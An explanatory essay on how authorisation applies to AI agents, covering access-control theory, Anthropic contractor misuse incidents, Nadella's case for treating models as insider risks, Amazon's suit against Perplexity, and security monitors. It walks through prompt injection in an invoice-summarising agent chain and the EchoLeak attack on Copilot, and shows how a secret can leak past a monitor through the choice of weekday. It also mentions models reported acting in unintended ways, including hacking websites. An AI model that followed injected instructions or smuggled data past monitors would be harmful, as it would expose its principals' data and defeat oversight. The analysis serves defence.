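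In another British case, a man named Lennon bombarded his former employer with emails after it dismissed him. A district judge found that he had no case to answer, because the company's computer was designed to receive emails and so he was authorised to send all of them. The Divisional Court overturned that decision, and Lennon eventually pleaded guilty. A company that accepts email from strangers has agreed to receive messages, but this one would have refused if Lennon had asked to send a flood of them.

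### Contextual integrity

An owner's consent is not enough to justify sharing information about somebody else. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum developed a theory of privacy called contextual integrity, most fully in her book *Privacy in Context* (2010). The theory judges each flow of information by the norms of the setting it comes from. A flow has five features: who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what type of information it is, and the terms on which it passes, such as in confidence or because a law requires it. Changing one of them can turn a proper disclosure into a violation.

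Suppose a warehouse worker at the small firm emails in a doctor's note, and the AI assistant forwards it. Only the recipient differs between these two emails:

| | Email to the insurer | Email to a customer |
|---|---|---|
| **Sender** | The assistant, for the firm | The assistant, for the firm |
| **Recipient** | The insurer that covers sick pay | A customer who asks why an order is late |
| **Subject** | The warehouse worker | The warehouse worker |
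| **Type of information** | The illness named in the note | The illness named in the note |
| **Terms** | In confidence | In confidence |

The insurer needs the information to pay the claim, and a worker who hands in a note expects the firm to use it for that purpose. The customer has no such role, even if they promise to keep the illness secret. The access matrix cannot distinguish the emails, because each requires only permission to read the mailbox and send from it.

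Contextual integrity can also conflict with what an owner wants. If the director told the assistant to send the note to the customer, the owner of the mailbox would approve, but the email would still violate the norms under which the worker provided the note. People who appeal to "purpose" therefore have to say whether they mean the purpose of whoever controls the system or of the setting the information came from. Nissenbaum does not treat existing norms as final, because a new practice may serve the aims of medicine or employment better than an old one. Her theory gives less guidance where norms have not yet formed. People have settled expectations about who may see a doctor's note, but probably not about whether an assistant may read everyone's notes to summarise a mailbox.

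### Putting purpose into the mechanism

Some computer scientists have tried to build purpose into access controls. In *Purpose Based Access Control for Privacy Protection in Relational Database Systems* (2008), Ji-Won Byun and Ninghui Li label data with the purposes for which it may and may not be used. Every request also has a purpose. The purposes form a tree, with general ones such as "marketing" above specific ones such as "newsletter".

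The database grants a request only if it passes two tests. Its purpose must be one of the allowed purposes or lie below one in the tree. It must also not be a prohibited purpose, or lie above or below one. Suppose a customer lets a shop use an email address for marketing but prohibits offers from other companies, which the tree places under marketing. The database would respond as follows:

- **Newsletter:** granted, because it comes under marketing and the customer has not prohibited it.
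- **Offers from other companies:** refused, because the customer has prohibited them.
- **Marketing in general:** refused, because it includes offers from other companies.
- **Debt collection:** refused, because the customer never allowed it.

This is an exact rule that a machine can check, but someone has to tell the machine the purpose of each request. In Byun and Li's design, users state their purpose and the database checks whether their role entitles them to claim it. A warehouse worker cannot claim to be sending the newsletter, but a marketing employee can claim it and then sell the addresses. The check limits which purposes each person can falsely claim, but it cannot establish that a permitted claim is true or control what people do with the data afterwards.

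The police computer in *Bignell* had a manual version of this system. Operators asked for a reason and logged it, but the two officers got around this by lying. An AI agent could state a purpose with every request more reliably than a busy employee, but a prompt injection could make it state a false one. Recording purposes is still useful because an investigator can later compare the stated reason with what happened. The officers' false reasons would have been evidence against them if the law had made purpose the test.

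### Contractors who used Anthropic's models outside their work

People who have some legitimate access to AI systems can misuse it in the same way. Data-labelling contractors, for example, need access to models because they rate or write examples that developers use to train and test them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes an incident from the August 2026 risk report of the AI developer Anthropic. A few data-labelling contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a string of characters that lets software use the models. They then used models outside their assigned work. The access path stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the filters that block help with biological weapons.

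On most views, this is unauthorised, because the contractors exploited a flaw to get the key. The answer would depend on purpose if Anthropic had issued them the key for labelling and they had used it for their own projects. The controls would have allowed every request, but a supporter of the purpose view would still call the use unauthorised, as with the employee who had the key to feed the pets.

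On this view, even harmless use can be unauthorised. Members of a private online group used a contractor's credentials and information from a data leak to reach Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it, according to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, which cites Bloomberg. They reportedly used it for tasks such as building simple websites. But Anthropic had limited the model to selected partners because it thought the model could enable dangerous cyberattacks, and the group's members were not partners. It is unclear whether this is the same incident as the one in the risk report.

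The Next Web also describes a larger gap between what Anthropic's controls allowed and what the company wanted. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting meant only for internal use switched off the biological-weapons filters and the logging of suspicious conversations for about 50,000 people on the company's human feedback platforms. Anthropic later had a model search the users' messages in around 133 million exchanges. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, and all but 62 of these came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

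For eleven months, the controls permitted something Anthropic did not want, and hardly anyone seems to have taken advantage of it. Many users may not have known that the filters were off, so this is only weak evidence that people keep to their purpose when nothing forces them to. The contractors who obtained the key did not keep to their purpose, and Anthropic learned of this only through an outside tip. Anthropic contained the access to Mythos Preview within 90 minutes of finding out and closed the path the same day. The contractors' assigned work was enough to identify the misuse, but when no control enforces a limit, somebody has to notice that people have crossed it.

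### Fair notice and ordinary conduct

Critics of the purpose view object that people cannot obey limits they cannot know. Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, stresses that a criminal law has to give fair notice of what it forbids. An owner's unspoken wishes give no such notice. British law partly addresses this by requiring that an offender know the access is unauthorised. Recklessness is not enough, according to the CPS's *Computer Misuse Act*, guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales. An employee is guilty only if the employer clearly defined the limits of their authority. To establish this, prosecutors look at the employment contract, spoken advice and office practice.

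This protects people who make honest mistakes, but it also means that an employee escapes conviction if the employer never explained a limit, even when the employer would obviously have objected. In practice, the criminal law enforces limits that the owner has communicated, which brings it closer to "allowed by the rules" than to "wanted by the owner".

Another objection is that the view would turn ordinary behaviour into crime, which was one of the Supreme Court's reasons in *Van Buren*. *Norms of Computer Trespass* reports a survey by Matthew Kugler, who asked 593 American adults to rate how authorised various computer uses were, from one (not at all) to six (very much). An employee who sold the employer's trade secrets from a work computer averaged 1.43. An employee who checked the weather for personal reasons averaged 2.32, the highest score of any scenario but still well towards the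 unauthorised end. Yet 60 per cent thought checking the weather deserved no punishment and another 32 per cent thought it deserved something like a parking ticket, whereas 77 per cent thought selling the secrets should be a serious crime.

Kerr concludes that jurors' sense of the word "authorised" is a poor guide to who should be convicted. The survey suggests a reply to the objection, because respondents seem to have treated permission and punishment as separate questions. A firm can regard an employee's use of a computer as unauthorised and just ask them to stop, and an AI company can cancel a contractor's key without claiming that anyone committed a crime. Sacharoff, a law professor at the University of Arkansas, blames flaws in criminal trespass law itself for arbitrary enforcement and the punishment of innocent behaviour, and suggests abolishing the CFAA's trespass provision. Owners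 could still decide who may use their systems, but minor breaches would no longer carry the threat of prison.

Written rules can reduce the uncertainty, but they may not state what the owner wants. Kerr notes that a co-founder of MySpace, an early social network, broke the site's terms by giving a false age on his own profile. One study he cites found that only 1.4 per cent of users read software licences in full.

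### Why some uncertainty remains

Even an owner who writes rules carefully for attentive readers will leave some cases unclear. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart called this the "open texture" of rules in *The Concept of Law* (1961). His best-known example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park, which plainly covers a car but may or may not cover a toy car with an electric motor. Hart argued that such cases arise because rule-makers cannot foresee every combination of facts and have not settled what they want in cases they never considered. Someone then has to weigh the quiet of the park against children's enjoyment and decide whether to allow the toy car.

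A rule that contractors may use an AI model only for assigned work has the same structure. Building a website for a friend clearly breaks it. It is less clear whether a contractor breaks it by asking the model to explain a technical term in a text they have to label, or by trying a few extra questions to understand its mistakes. The company may never have thought about such uses, and then there is no existing wish for a court, or software that tries to infer wishes, to discover. On Hart's view, doubt about these cases does not make the rule useless, because most uses are clearly allowed or clearly forbidden. The criminal law also mostly reaches the clear cases if it requires offenders to have known that their access was unauthorised.

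The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller thought that purpose matters even where the words seem clear. In 1958, replying to an earlier version of Hart's example, he imagined local patriots who want to put a working army truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but whoever made the rule may not have meant to exclude it. Similarly, a contractor who tests a leaked key once to report the leak has used the model outside assigned work, but the company might well be grateful.

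## The case that checking permissions step by step cannot secure an AI agent

Some people judge an action by the system's controls and others by the owner's purposes, but both judge actions one at a time. Some researchers think this is the wrong way to secure an AI agent. For example, an assistant may be allowed to read a firm's payment records and to email anybody, and harm comes only when it reads the records and then emails them at a stranger's suggestion. These researchers think security should limit what an agent can bring about through any sequence of permitted steps.

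The idea is older than language models. Some of the programmers who built capability-based computers reached it after access lists had failed them, and theorists reached it by asking what a monitor can prevent. Recent work on agents adopts parts of it. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) still want software to check every tool call, but they name limiting the combined effect of a series of permitted calls as one of the two main unsolved problems.

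### Models as insider risks

Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, is the best-known person to argue for a version of this view. In October 2026, his *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (Nadella, 2026) urged companies to treat AI models like powerful employees who might make mistakes or come under someone else's control. Anthropic and OpenAI had spent months disclosing incidents in which their models acted in unintended ways. Mijares Torres (2026) reports in *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella calls for 'emergency brake' on advanced AI* that these included a false tip in a homicide case and several hacks of other organisations' websites.

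The term "insider risk" comes from personnel security. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) quotes a definition that covers insiders who use their "authorized access, wittingly or unwittingly, to do harm". Every insider has authorised access under this definition, so checking for authorisation cannot identify the dangerous ones. The paper argues that a model whose goals differ from those its developers intended may pose the same risk to a government agency as a member of staff.

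Nadella argues that engineers could trace what a traditional program did to a particular path through its code, but cannot do this with a model. He concludes that a company should assume from the start that the model is compromised, and keep the controls on its access and actions outside the model. He also wants tamper-proof records of every meaningful action, and an authorised person who can always stop a model in the middle of a task. He says models must show their reasoning, but does not think anyone can depend on it. Using one model to watch another can help, though it may leave a company with "nested black boxes".

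Much of this is compatible with the view that controls define authorisation. Nadella lists "limit privileges" among the practices to keep, and his demand that a program be unable to tamper with the controls on it matches one of Anderson's requirements for a reference monitor. He adds the assumption that a model with exactly the right permissions may still misuse them. Microsoft supplies AI infrastructure to other companies and would probably sell some of the controls he recommends, but readers can judge the argument without relying on his word.

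### Hardy's compiler

The standard example of harm through legitimate permissions comes from Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*. Hardy says the story is nearly true, with inessential details changed. It happened about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

1. Tymshare's customers used a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run. The compiler also collected statistics on which features of the programming language people used, and wrote them to a file called STAT in a directory called SYSX.
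2. To make this possible, staff gave the compiler a licence to write to files in that directory.
3. The same directory held the company's billing records, in a file called BILL.
4. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output, which helps programmers to find errors. One user had learned the name of the billing file and typed that.
5. The compiler asked the operating system to open BILL for writing. The operating system found that the compiler had the licence, and opened the file.
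6. The compiler wrote the debugging output over the billing records, and Tymshare lost them.

The operating system had checked whether the compiler could write to the file, when it should have checked whether the user who chose the file could. The compiler ran with two sets of permissions, one from the user and one from its licence, and in Hardy's phrase it "serves two masters". It needed the licence only for the statistics and the user's permissions only for the debugging output, but it had no way to specify which set a request should use.

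It is hard to say which step was unauthorised. The user typed a file name where the compiler asked for one, the compiler treated it like any other name, and the operating system followed its rules. Hardy traces the error to when staff granted the licence, because the code for debugging output had been correct until then. To catch the error in advance, they would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

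The obvious repairs do not work well. The compiler could refuse to write outside the user's own directory, but people had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse any file in SYSX, but some users had legitimate access to that directory, and the directory did not yet exist when the programmers wrote this part of the compiler. It could refuse BILL by name, but somebody would have to update it whenever a new sensitive file appeared. Tymshare added a command that let a program choose which of its two sets of permissions to use, but some programs needed more than two, and the command did not cover permissions for things other than files. The rule for opening a file eventually contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

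### Ambient authority

*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) uses the term ambient authority for authority that a program exercises but does not select, such as the compiler's licence. The paper compares it to a world without keys, where doors open by themselves for anyone permitted to enter. A caretaker showing a visitor round such a building could not try a door with only the visitor's permissions. Every door would open for the caretaker, and the visitor could walk in too.

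Miller and colleagues consider it a myth that access lists and capabilities are interchangeable, although both can record the same access matrix. With access lists, a program refers to a file by a name that carries no permission, so a user can supply the name of a file that the user may not touch. A capability does carry the permission, so Hardy's solution was to have the user hand the compiler a capability for the output file. A user without a capability for BILL could not hand one over, and the compiler would use its own separate capability for the statistics.

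Unix users can see both arrangements in two commands that copy a file. Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained*, contrast them:

- With "cp", the user types two file names and the program opens the files itself. Since the user might type any name, the program needs permission to open everything the user can open.
- With "cat", the user can have the command shell open the two files first and pass them to the program already open. The program then needs access to those two files and nothing else.

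In practice "cat" also runs with all the user's permissions, although it does not need them here. An AI assistant that logs in to the mailbox and the payment system each morning and then waits for requests is like "cp". It has to be ready for whatever the bookkeeper might ask, so its credentials cover far more than any one request needs.

Capabilities would have saved the billing file because the user had no right to it. They help less if the bookkeeper properly gives the assistant access to everything it uses, and a stranger's email then affects what the assistant does with that access. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, by Rajani, Garg and Rezk, gives the first formal definition of freedom from such attacks, for programs written in a simple language. It relates this freedom to the integrity of information flow, which concerns whether untrusted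 input can influence something that should depend only on trusted sources. A list of who may use what does not record such influence.

### Permission and authority

Miller and Shapiro distinguish two meanings of "access". A program's permissions are what it may do directly. Its authority is everything it can cause, either directly or through other programs it may interact with. In their example, Alice may read a file and Bob may not. If Alice sends Bob copies of the text, Bob has authority to read the file, although he still lacks permission.

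In the small firm, the warehouse worker has no access to the mailbox. But if the worker can ask the AI assistant what a customer wrote and get an answer, the worker has authority to read the mail. If the assistant acts on a stranger's email, the stranger has some authority over the payment system, though no administrator gave the stranger a row in the matrix. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman studied whether a new right might appear in a cell of the matrix. Even an exact answer to that question can miss authority that spreads through the assistant, because it can spread without changing any cell.

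What Bob can bring about depends on both the permissions and how Alice behaves. The permissions alone give only an outer limit, so the answer for any particular file is either "no" or "maybe". If Alice is a short program that passes on only the first line of the file, an auditor can read the program and rule out the rest. Nobody can do the same for a language model, so a cautious firm has to assume that the assistant might pass on anything its permissions allow. Nadella's advice to assume that a model is compromised amounts to much the same thing.

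Miller and Shapiro also find it unclear whether Saltzer and Schroeder meant their principle of least privilege to minimise permissions or authority. An assistant that is allowed only to read one mailbox and write to one colleague has few permissions, but if the colleague acts on everything the assistant writes, the assistant has nearly as much authority as the colleague.

### The invoice request in a chain of agents

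Companies increasingly divide a task among several agents, and the user's limits can be lost each time one agent hands work to another. Suppose the firm replaces its assistant with a coordinator that assigns work to three helper agents: one reads mail, one looks up payments and one sends mail. The bookkeeper again asks for a summary of this week's invoices. One email in the mailbox is from a stranger. It looks like an invoice but includes a request for a list of the firm's recent payments.

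| Step | Permission that covers it | What happens to the bookkeeper's limit |
|---|---|---|
| The bookkeeper asks the coordinator for a summary | The bookkeeper may read mail, view payments and send mail, and may use the coordinator for all three | The request implies a limit: read the invoices and report back to the bookkeeper |
| The coordinator tells the mail reader to fetch the invoices | The mail reader may read the whole mailbox | The instruction says what to fetch but not who may see the results |
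| The mail reader returns the invoices, including the stranger's request | The mail reader may report what it reads to the coordinator | The stranger's words now reach the coordinator in a report from one of the firm's own agents |
| The coordinator asks the payments helper for recent payments | The payments helper may view the payment system | Nothing in the instruction shows that the bookkeeper did not ask for this |
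| The coordinator has the mail sender email the list to the stranger | The mail sender may write to any address, because the firm often deals with new suppliers | The list leaves the firm, and nothing at this step records that the report was for the bookkeeper |

The limit first disappears when the coordinator passes on part of the task without saying whom the result is for. The stranger's text exploits this omission at the next step. When the mail server receives the last message, it can check only that the credential is valid and that the sender is allowed to send mail. The message would look the same if the bookkeeper had asked the firm's agents to send a supplier a list of payments.

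Someone who judges authorisation by the owner's purposes would call the last step unauthorised, since neither the bookkeeper nor the director wanted it. People who doubt step-by-step checking can agree, but they object that the machine making the check lacks the facts needed to reach that verdict. Someone who judges authorisation by the controls could answer that the firm should have withheld the mail sender, since the task only needed a summary. That would have worked here, but somebody would have had to know in advance which helpers each task needs.

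Surapani and colleagues suggest that systems keep two records to deal with this. One traces who gave authority to whom, from the user through the company and its agents to the tool. The other traces where each piece of content came from. A mailbox appears in both because an agent needs permission to use it and anyone may have written the text in it. In the invoice example, the first record would have shown nothing wrong with the email, but the second would have shown that the idea of sending it came from outside.

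A human bookkeeper can also fall for a fraudulent email, but Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, gives some reasons to think the problem is worse with software. Manipulating a colleague takes effort, and organisations train people to resist it, whereas anyone who can influence what an agent reads may be able to steer it. A person who approves a change can also be questioned and disciplined afterwards, but nobody is responsible for an agent's approval unless the organisation has assigned that responsibility to someone.

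The firm controls all four of its agents, but if the stranger were a real supplier whose own agent negotiated with the coordinator, neither company could inspect or stop the whole exchange. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, that failures can arise from interactions between agents that no single organisation's controls cover. Each company might check every step on its own side and still miss the combined effect of both companies' steps.

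### EchoLeak

Researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, found a real case of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their company's emails and documents. They published it in June 2025 under the name EchoLeak. An outsider could send an employee an ordinary-looking email containing instructions for the assistant. The employee did not have to open it or click on anything. If the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot could retrieve the email along with confidential material and follow the instructions. Its answer could then cause the employee's software to send some of that material to the outsider automatically.

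Copilot had permission to read both the email and the confidential material, because the employee did. Aim Labs called the flaw an "LLM scope violation", meaning that untrusted text from outside had led the model to use trusted data without the user's consent. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, fixed it on its own servers, and said no customers had been affected.

EchoLeak is good evidence that an outsider can gain authority over data without obtaining any permission to read it, but weaker evidence that controls could not have stopped the attack. The attack also had to get past filters that Microsoft had built to catch hidden instructions and suspicious links, and Microsoft stopped it by correcting its system.

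### What a monitor can enforce

Some limits on checking would remain even if the engineers made no mistakes. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), asked which rules a monitor can enforce by watching a program run and stopping it just before it breaks a rule. A run, in this setting, is the sequence of steps that a program takes from start to finish. The monitor sees the steps so far. It does not know what the program will do next, or what it would have done if its data had been different. A rule that such a monitor can enforce has to meet three conditions:

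1. The rule judges each run by itself. There must be some test *p* such that a system obeys the rule exactly when *p*(*r*) is true of every run *r* that the system can produce.
2. A run that has gone wrong stays wrong. If *p* is false of the first few steps, it is false of every longer run that starts with them. A monitor cannot let a bad beginning pass in the hope that later steps will repair it, because the run might stop there.
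3. A run that breaks the rule does so at some definite point. If *p*(*r*) is false, there is a number *i* such that *p* is already false of the first *i* steps of *r*.

Rules that meet all three are safety properties, which state that a particular bad thing never happens. (This sense of "safety" differs from the one in Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman's theorem.) "Nobody opens a file without permission" is a safety property. So is "Nobody waits more than ten minutes to use the printer", because it is broken at a definite moment. "Nobody waits for ever to use the printer" is not, because however long someone has waited, the printer might still become free. Schneider proved that monitors of this kind can enforce only safety properties, and he adds that they cannot enforce all of them.

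The monitor in the theorem is more powerful than an ordinary permission check because it can remember earlier steps. A payment system that refuses any payment over $500 would let an agent make twenty payments of $400. A monitor that kept a running total could stop the agent at $2,000. The theorem therefore still allows for many better step-by-step checks, including some of the limits on accumulated actions that agents now lack.

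A monitor also has to be able to intervene in time. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, extends the theory to actions that a monitor can observe but not prevent. For example, once a firm has instructed its bank to transfer money, the firm's monitor may detect the transfer but cannot stop it. To enforce a rule against the transfer, the monitor has to block the instruction.

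### Comparing runs

Rules about information flow fail Schneider's first condition. The classic example is noninterference, from Goguen and Meseguer's *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982). SRI, the research institute where the theory was developed, explains that one part of a system does not interfere with another if nothing the first does can affect what is later visible to the second. Testing this requires comparing runs. Suppose the firm's payment records were different but everything else were the same. If the stranger would always receive the same emails, the emails reveal nothing about the payments.

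Suppose the firm does not want outsiders to know whether it has paid a supplier called Acme. The assistant emails a stranger to promise a full reply, naming Tuesday if the firm has paid and Wednesday if it has not. Anyone who knows the pattern learns the secret from the day. A monitor that watches one run sees only a polite email that mentions a day, and the same email would be harmless if the assistant always wrote "Tuesday". Whether the email reveals the secret depends on what the assistant would have written if the payment status had been different, in a run that never took place.

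Stopping some runs can even create a leak. If the assistant picks the day at random, all four combinations of payment and day are possible, and the day reveals nothing. Suppose a monitor stops the run whenever the firm has paid and the assistant picks Tuesday, or the firm has not paid and the assistant picks Wednesday. A promise to reply on Wednesday would then reveal that the firm has paid. This cannot happen with a safety property, because if none of a system's runs does the bad thing, removing some of them cannot introduce one that does.

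A monitor of Schneider's type therefore cannot enforce noninterference exactly, but it can enforce a stricter rule that guarantees the same result. Schneider's example is a ban on sending any message after reading a file. The monitor needs only two states: it starts in one that permits everything, switches to the other when the program reads a file, and from then on stops the program if it tries to send. If there is no other channel out, the file's contents cannot escape, and the monitor does not need to analyse what a message reveals.

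The rule also stops harmless runs. Under Schneider's ban, an assistant that has opened an invoice could not email the supplier to say that it had arrived. A monitor could even prevent every leak by never letting the program start. A more useful monitor would track which data had influenced each message and restrict only the messages influenced by confidential data, which is the idea behind information flow control. This monitor would still usually have to block some messages that reveal nothing, because it restricts messages according to where their contents came from.

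For AI agents, the result means that no monitor can let every harmless email through and stop every leak, however closely it watches the agent. But most firms do not need a guarantee against secrets hidden in a choice of weekday. A rule that payment records may go only to the bank and the accountant would have stopped the email in the invoice example, though it would also occasionally refuse a supplier's honest request.

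### Whether the line has only moved

Critics can object that a limit on consequences is just another rule about what an agent may do. If the firm caps its assistant's payments at $2,000 a week, or bans it from sending messages after reading a file, any payment or message that breaks those rules is unauthorised. The distinction between authorised and unauthorised then applies to sequences of steps and their results instead of single steps, but somebody still has to draw it.

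The objection is correct but limited. Schneider defines a security policy as a statement of which executions are unacceptable, and treats access control and information flow as two examples. Nadella wants an authorised person to be able to stop a model, so he needs some way to determine who is authorised. This matters even more in his design than in an ordinary one, because whoever holds the emergency brake can interrupt everything the company's agents are doing.

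But where the line is drawn matters in practice. The director can probably say that payment records should not go to strangers, even though the bookkeeper cannot list every step that a summary may require. A machine can enforce the director's rule without knowing why the agent is sending a message. The rule protects the records equally well whether the agent has made a mistake, has followed a stranger's instructions or has goals of its own, so the people who write such rules need to predict much less about the agent.

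These safeguards still depend on knowing what the owner wants. A new accountant starts out as a stranger, and the director has to decide when that changes. The weekly cap limits how much the firm can lose, but it treats $400 paid to a fraudster the same as $400 paid to a supplier. Anyone who wants to recover the money has to show that the firm never meant to make the payment.

Some protections do work without distinguishing authorised from unauthorised access. With a backup, Tymshare could have restored its billing file whether an attacker, a careless customer or an authorised employee had overwritten it with debugging output. A bank that holds large payments for a day gives the firm time to cancel them without first deciding whether the assistant had authority to make them. Such measures work best for changes that someone can reverse, and they could not have made the list of payments secret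 again once the stranger had read it.

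## Whose permission counts when several parties have a say

In the small firm, the director can settle most doubts about what the AI assistant may do. But when an agent works on another company's website, nobody has authority over everyone involved, and the website's owner may forbid what the agent's user wants. In August 2026, a US federal appeals court ruled on such a dispute for the first time. The AI company Perplexity had built an agent that shops on Amazon for its users, and Amazon wanted it to stop.

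### How Comet shops on Amazon

The agent, which Perplexity calls the Assistant, is an optional part of Comet, a web browser that runs on the user's own computer. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* describes how it handles a request:

1. The user tells the Assistant what to find or buy.
2. The Assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
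3. Perplexity's servers work out how to navigate the site and send instructions back to the user's computer.
4. The browser carries out the instructions. Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's.

The Assistant places orders inside the customer's password-protected account. Amazon therefore receives requests from a real customer's computer and account, with little to show that software is choosing what to click. Perplexity could have had the browser send a "user-agent string", a short text showing that an AI agent was active, but chose not to. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) points out that browsers and privacy tools leave out such identification every day.

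Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products could not use the shop, according to The National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website*. Amazon later detected and blocked the Assistant, but only for a time. In November 2025 it sued under the CFAA and California's computer-crime law. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* reports that Amazon accused Perplexity of covertly entering private accounts, creating security risks and ignoring repeated requests to stop. Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to keep customers from using Comet because AI agents "don't have eyeballs" to see its advertising.

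### *Power Ventures* and the March injunction

On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant off Amazon while the case continued. She found that customers had given the Assistant permission to use their accounts, but that Amazon would probably win because it had not given permission itself. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) noted that the ruling raised important questions for websites and for companies that make agents.

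Judge Chesney relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 Ninth Circuit decision. Power ran a rival social network. It offered people money to recruit their friends and, with their consent, sent invitations through their Facebook accounts. Facebook told Power to stop and blocked its IP addresses, and Power switched to new ones. The court held that the users' consent was not enough once Facebook had refused, because Power needed permission both from the users, who controlled their own data, and from Facebook, which stored it on its servers.

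The judges in *Power Ventures* compared this to a bank. A woman who keeps jewellery in a safe deposit box may lend a friend the key, but if the friend turns up with a shotgun, the bank can throw him out and forbid him to return. The comparison is persuasive when the friend endangers everyone in the building, but less so if the bank's only complaint is that he walks past its advertisements. How well it applies to shopping agents therefore depends a lot on how dangerous they are.

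In *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), Jones Day read the March ruling as extending the *Power Ventures* principle to AI agents. McCarthy (2026), in *When Can Amazon Block an Agentic AI Service?*, called the ruling "a shockingly poor effort" to apply the statute to a new technology. The order never took effect because the Ninth Circuit paused it on the day it was due to start, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

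### The user "accesses" Amazon

On 4 August, three Ninth Circuit judges overturned the injunction without deciding whose permission counted. The CFAA applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, so the judges first asked who had accessed Amazon. They took "access" to mean entering a computer system and "whoever" to mean a person or an organisation. They concluded that the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). Perplexity, as a company, could count as "whoever", but its servers never contacted Amazon's. The user was therefore the one who had accessed Amazon, with the Assistant's help.

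The judges used this reasoning to distinguish *Power Ventures* without overruling it. Wu quotes their observation that the earlier court had "assumed without discussion" that Power accessed Facebook, and had spent most of its analysis on authorisation. Power's own systems had also caused messages to go out on Facebook without passing through a user's computer. The rule that both the user and the platform must agree therefore still stands, but a platform can rely on it only after showing that the company it is suing itself accessed the platform.

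The judges also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour. They worried that Amazon's interpretation could make its customers guilty of conspiracy or aiding a crime for sending an agent to shop. They found Amazon's evidence of harm weak, because part of it was the possibility that the Assistant might not choose the best price or product. Amazon's security concerns did not convince them either.

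They left several questions open:

- **Control.** A provider might control its agent in such a way that the provider itself enters the website. The judges did not decide what would amount to this.
- **The provider's own servers.** Cooley's lawyers think a provider whose servers contact the website directly runs a greater risk, because the ruling relied on the user's computer as a relay.
- **Other laws.** Amazon may still have claims in contract or tort, and a footnote in the opinion confirms that it can regulate customers' access through its terms of service.

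The decision also concerned only Amazon's likely chances, on the evidence available at that stage.

If the customer is the one accessing the site, the customer may also be the one breaking the law, as Techdirt warns. A customer who uses their own account has a good defence, because Amazon gave them the account, but *Van Buren* left open whether terms of service can make access unauthorised. Treating the agent as a tool may also leave nobody liable under the CFAA when it breaks into a system that no human told it to enter, because the statute requires intentional access.

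On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, according to FindLaw. The court refused Amazon's latest bid on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Later that month, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). If the statement was about how Comet communicates with Amazon, the August ruling could lose its factual basis.

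At a hearing on 20 November, the trial judge indicated that a claim about tinkering by Perplexity's employees might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). Because employees are people, such a claim could avoid the problem that defeated the injunction. On 1 December, Eslinger (2026) reported in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* that the judge had since narrowed the suit but allowed Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed. The August ruling was about a browser running on the user's own machine, so the answer could be different for the mobile version if it sends its requests by another route.

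### The shop's wishes and the customer's

Amazon argues that a business should be able to decide whom it deals with. Its spokesperson compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which have to respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. That decision has little effect if the app can order in a customer's name without identifying itself. In its court filing, Amazon called Comet "a textbook violation" of the law (Konnath, 2026, *Amazon Urges 9th Circ. To Uphold Block On Perplexity AI Bot*).

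Wu notes that Amazon's own "Buy for Me" feature completes purchases on other retailers' websites for its customers, and cites a report that some brands were upset to find their products included without permission. Those brands may have a fair complaint too, so the example does not refute Amazon's argument. But it shows how many companies would gain a veto if any website could make an agent's visit a federal offence by objecting.

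In September 2026 Amazon blocked another agent, Meta's Muse, without winning a CFAA claim. Muse is an assistant that can shop for its users, and Meta had declined Amazon's request to remove Amazon's store from it. Customers who tried to use Muse on Amazon saw a message that an unauthorised agent was breaking the conditions they had agreed to. Constantin describes both the block and the amended complaint as relying on contract law rather than hacking law. But a block works only while Amazon can recognise the agent, and Amazon says that Muse does not identify itself while browsing.

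Several civil-liberties groups supported Perplexity. The EFF wrote its *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026) with Firefox maker Mozilla, the AI research group EleutherAI and others. The brief argues that users operate the Assistant, so Perplexity does not access Amazon at all. The ACLU and the Knight First Amendment Institute also urged the court to reject Amazon's broad interpretation, according to the Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*.

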